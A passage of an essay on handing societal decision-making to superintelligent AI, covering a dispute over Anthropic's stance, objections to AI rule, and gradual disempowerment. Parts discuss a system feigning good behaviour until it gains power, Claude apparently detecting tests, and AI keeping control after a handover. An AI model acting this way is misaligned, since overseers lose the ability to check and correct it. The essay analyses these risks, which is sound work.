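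*Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), a report on the news site Axios, brought the dispute to the wider public on 25 November. Unnamed sources told Mills that some Anthropic employees agree that humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. They compare this to driving, arguing that people ought to drive much less once driverless cars are clearly safer than human drivers.

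Mills also collected past remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February he said that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". In a 2024 essay he imagined an economy in which AI systems might distribute resources according to what they thought made sense to reward in people, perhaps based on human values. But he had also said there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if people made worse decisions. A company slide from several years earlier, revealed in a lawsuit, described a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Mowshowitz doubts that the slide ever received full corporate approval, and adds that it was not Amodei speaking.

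Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026) reports that he said AI must answer to "legitimate democratic processes". He also compared rule by AI to autocracy, which he said would be wrong even if it made decisions more efficiently. Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) points out that his reply did not address his earlier remarks.

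Amodei's rivals had already taken the other side. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people "should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". In September he had told the United Nations Security Council that AI systems could make decisions that people "no longer understand or control". Amodei accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based" positioning, since they sell much the same automation as Anthropic. Anthropic's competitors gain if the public associates handover with Anthropic, but that doesn't make Wang or Altman insincere. On 30 November, the office of Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, published *We need to draw a line in the sand*, which called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI.

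Williams does not believe Amodei's denial, and argues that it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports handover and that other leaders at Anthropic have been much more explicit. Williams's earlier essay, *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (2026), criticised effective altruism, a movement with many members in AI safety, for being too open to handing the future to AI. Teslo estimates that 30% to 40% of the AI safety community supports handover, but this is one observer's impression.

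Mowshowitz checked the denial against Amodei's other public statements and found it consistent with them. That seems the fairer reading of Amodei, because many of the remarks Mills quotes concern particular kinds of work, and the opinions of Amodei's colleagues aren't evidence of his own. Those opinions may still be good evidence of where the company is heading.

### Completing a task and governing

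In his reply, Amodei distinguished between letting AI govern society and letting it complete a task from beginning to end, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. Much of the disagreement depends on this distinction.

The distinction holds for these examples because people can define success beforehand. The car should arrive without hitting anyone, and the drug should help patients live longer. The distinction fails for public decisions, because a system that allocates a city's flats also has to decide what counts as need. Finding the fastest route for an ambulance is a "life-critical" task whose aim nobody disputes, but an AI that chooses which of two patients gets the last intensive-care bed has to judge whose life comes first.

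Promises of human control are similarly vague. The housing official who signs two hundred recommendations a day is formally in control of every one. A statement like Burnham's would rule out handover only if it specified what officials must be able to understand, or at least what they must be able to refuse without harming the people they serve.

### Objections to a ruler that everyone could read

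Suppose an AI ruler allocated everything by a ten-factor formula simple enough to print on a postcard, and nobody could ever remove the ruler or change the formula. Everyone could follow the ruler's decisions, so any objection that still applied would not depend on people being unable to understand them.

| Objection to AI rule | Made by | Applies to the postcard ruler? |
|---|---|---|
| Most people never agreed to it | Teslo, Zhou | Yes |
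| People have no single will for it to carry out | Zhou | Yes |
| Nobody should have absolute power | Zhou | Yes |
| People would no longer be useful to one another | Teslo | Yes, if machines did the work |
| Nobody could determine whether it was benevolent | Teslo | Hardly |
| People would not know what was happening | Yuval Noah Harari | No |

The historian Harari fears that within twenty years people will not understand finance, politics or science. In remarks Castro quotes, he imagines a world where "there are still clouds and trees and cats" but the systems in control are far beyond human understanding.

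Most of these objections also apply to the postcard ruler, so better tools for reading AI systems would not satisfy Teslo or Zhou. But incomprehensibility makes the problems they describe worse. People who voted for the postcard ruler would know what they were agreeing to, as a patient does when a surgeon explains an operation, but they could only agree to trust a ruler they didn't understand. A group that always came last under the postcard ruler's formula could prove it, while under an incomprehensible system it might never be sure whether it had been treated unfairly or had just been unlucky.

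People's inability to understand an AI ruler is a bigger problem for Alexander than for his critics, because his proposal depends on people first determining that the ruler is kind. His critics can object to it without knowing whether it is kind.

### How people could tell that it was kind

The phrase "to our own satisfaction" does not specify whose satisfaction counts. A few hundred engineers might spend years examining a system and become confident that it was benevolent. Everyone else would then have to trust the engineers, some of whom might own shares in the company that built it. A very persuasive system might also convince people that it was benevolent when it was not.

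A system that was waiting for power would behave well while people could still switch it off, so good behaviour before the handover would reveal as little about a system's motives as it did with Asimov's Machines. Testers could try to convince a system that it had gained power and see what it did, but Claude already seems to suspect some tests, and a superintelligence would presumably be harder to fool.

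More hopefully, people could understand a system's goals without following its reasoning. The grandmasters could not follow AlphaZero's plan with the bishop, but they never doubted that it was trying to win. If interpretability tools could reliably show that a system had no plan to deceive anyone or to prevent people from switching it off, that would be very valuable, even if people still could not understand its views on housing. Current tools are best at picking up broad themes, and an intention to deceive might be one of them.

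Kindness is much more complicated than winning at chess, because it includes a view of what makes a life go well and how to weigh one person's life against another's. A superintelligence's version of kindness might consist of thousands of considerations, as its idea of a "settled" family did. Researchers might then be able to rule out some bad motives but not confirm that the rest added up to something people would recognise as good.

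People already rely on experts to tell them how to get what they want. A patient may trust an oncologist's forecast that a treatment will probably add six months of life, and still decide that six more months in hospital are not worth having. Asking an AI to arrange the world as it sees fit goes further, because the AI would also decide what is worth having. No record of accurate forecasts could show that it had judged this correctly.

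More time might help, as *AI 2040* assumes. Suppose that a handover in 2030 would have a 90% chance of going well, that ten years of research would raise this to 98%, and that a good outcome would last for the next 1,000 years. (These numbers are invented, and a bad outcome counts as zero.) The expected number of good years is

handover in 2030: 0.90 × 1,000 = 900

handover in 2040: 0.98 × 990 ≈ 970

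The ten-year delay gains about seventy years. But if researchers learned nothing during the decade, the chance would still be 90%, the second figure would fall to 891, and waiting would result in a small loss. The value of a delay therefore depends on what people can learn during it. If the system is incomprehensible, they may learn a lot about its motives or almost nothing, and they can't be sure beforehand which. The calculation also leaves out the people with the best reason to object to waiting, those who would die during the decade of diseases that a superintelligence could have cured.

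Alexander's request could also be self-defeating. Zhou hopes that if people write forcefully enough about what they want, a machine that receives control of humanity's future will "hand the pen right back". A benevolent AI that had just learned that 68% of Americans wanted humans to make all major decisions might well return control. People would then have taken an enormous risk to end up where they began, though the AI might still watch over them. If it kept control instead, people could not tell whether it had seen a danger that nobody else could understand or was not benevolent.

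### Not building it

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, dislikes the idea of handing government to AI but thinks the alternatives are either worse or so unstable that they would collapse. The only exception he knows of is "to not build superintelligent AIs in the first place". He thinks most AI companies know that people don't want a handover, but have no other solution and hope that a democratic one will emerge.

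Mowshowitz gives the computer scientist Boaz Barak as an example. Barak wants people to keep control by using AI systems to monitor other AI systems, so that well-behaved ones stay ahead of dangerous ones. Mowshowitz considers Barak's essay excellent of its kind. But the plan would need a limit on how fast AI improves, and Barak does not know a good way to set or enforce one.

Mowshowitz argues by elimination, so he could be wrong if he has overlooked an option. The most obvious one is a superintelligence with a narrow job and a mandate that people can end. However, Rost's own analysis partly supports Mowshowitz, because a successful system's mandate tends to grow, so a limited mandate might be a slow handover of government.

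Mowshowitz's option is weak because it requires everyone to comply. A country that refrained from building superintelligence might end up under another country's without ever having voted on it. The AI Futures Project expects that an agreement between the United States and China could hold for about ten years, which is already optimistic, but a permanent ban would have to hold indefinitely. However, people might lose less by forgoing superintelligence in government than in medicine. The studies of American children and Dutch births suggest that simple formulas already predict much of what anyone can predict about families, so a city could probably improve its housing office a good deal with systems that its officials understand.

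### Handover by drift

All these plans assume that somebody makes a decision. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a different route. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because they needed people to function. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, so it has reason to keep them fairly content. That reason weakens as AI systems take over more of this work, although elections may still take place on time. This shift could happen without any AI system seeking power, simply because each system is cheaper or better than the person it replaces.

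The changes can also reinforce one another. If most of a state's revenue comes from taxing a few AI companies, ministers will listen to those companies more than to voters. They may then pass laws that help the companies replace more workers, which would make the state depend on the companies even more.

Even *AI 2040*, which aims to spread power widely, has a version of this problem. If 8% of Americans do paid work and the rest live largely on a dividend, most people will depend on a government that no longer needs their labour. They would be rich, but could lose nearly everything if the government stopped paying. A constitution could guarantee the dividend, but people without jobs could not defend that guarantee by striking or refusing to pay taxes, as workers can.

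Suppose that a city's officials make all its decisions today, and that each year they pass a tenth of their remaining decisions to an AI system because it does those slightly better. The share still made by people after n years is

0.9ⁿ

People would make about 48% of the decisions after seven years and 12% after twenty. Each transfer of decisions to the AI might be sensible, and none would be large enough to become an election issue. In those twenty years, the council would never have voted on whether the AI should run the city.

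The companies that build AI may be the first to be governed by AI they cannot follow. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code in September 2026, according to The Straits Times. Amodei thinks it would be unwise to let AI develop new generations of AI without meaningful human supervision, but supervisors will probably find it harder to judge the AI's work as they write less of the code each year. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon, quoted by Mowshowitz, says that organisations with all sorts of goals end up advancing AI faster and "giving more of oneself to it".

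One remedy is to measure the shift of decisions from people to AI as it happens. Apollo Research, which studies the risks of advanced AI, wants companies to report to the government how much of their AI development they have automated. A city could similarly report what share of its decisions people still make, and hold a public vote whenever that share fell below a set level, such as half. Voters could understand what they were voting on even if they could not understand the AI system.

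A simple count would give every decision equal weight, even though one decision about who counts as homeless matters more than a thousand about repairs. It would also count recommendations that officials signed without reading as their own decisions. The city could instead give officials a random sample of cases without the system's recommendation, and record how often their decisions differed from the system's and whether they could explain why. If officials could no longer decide the cases themselves, the city would have depended on the system for some time, whatever share of the decisions they had signed.
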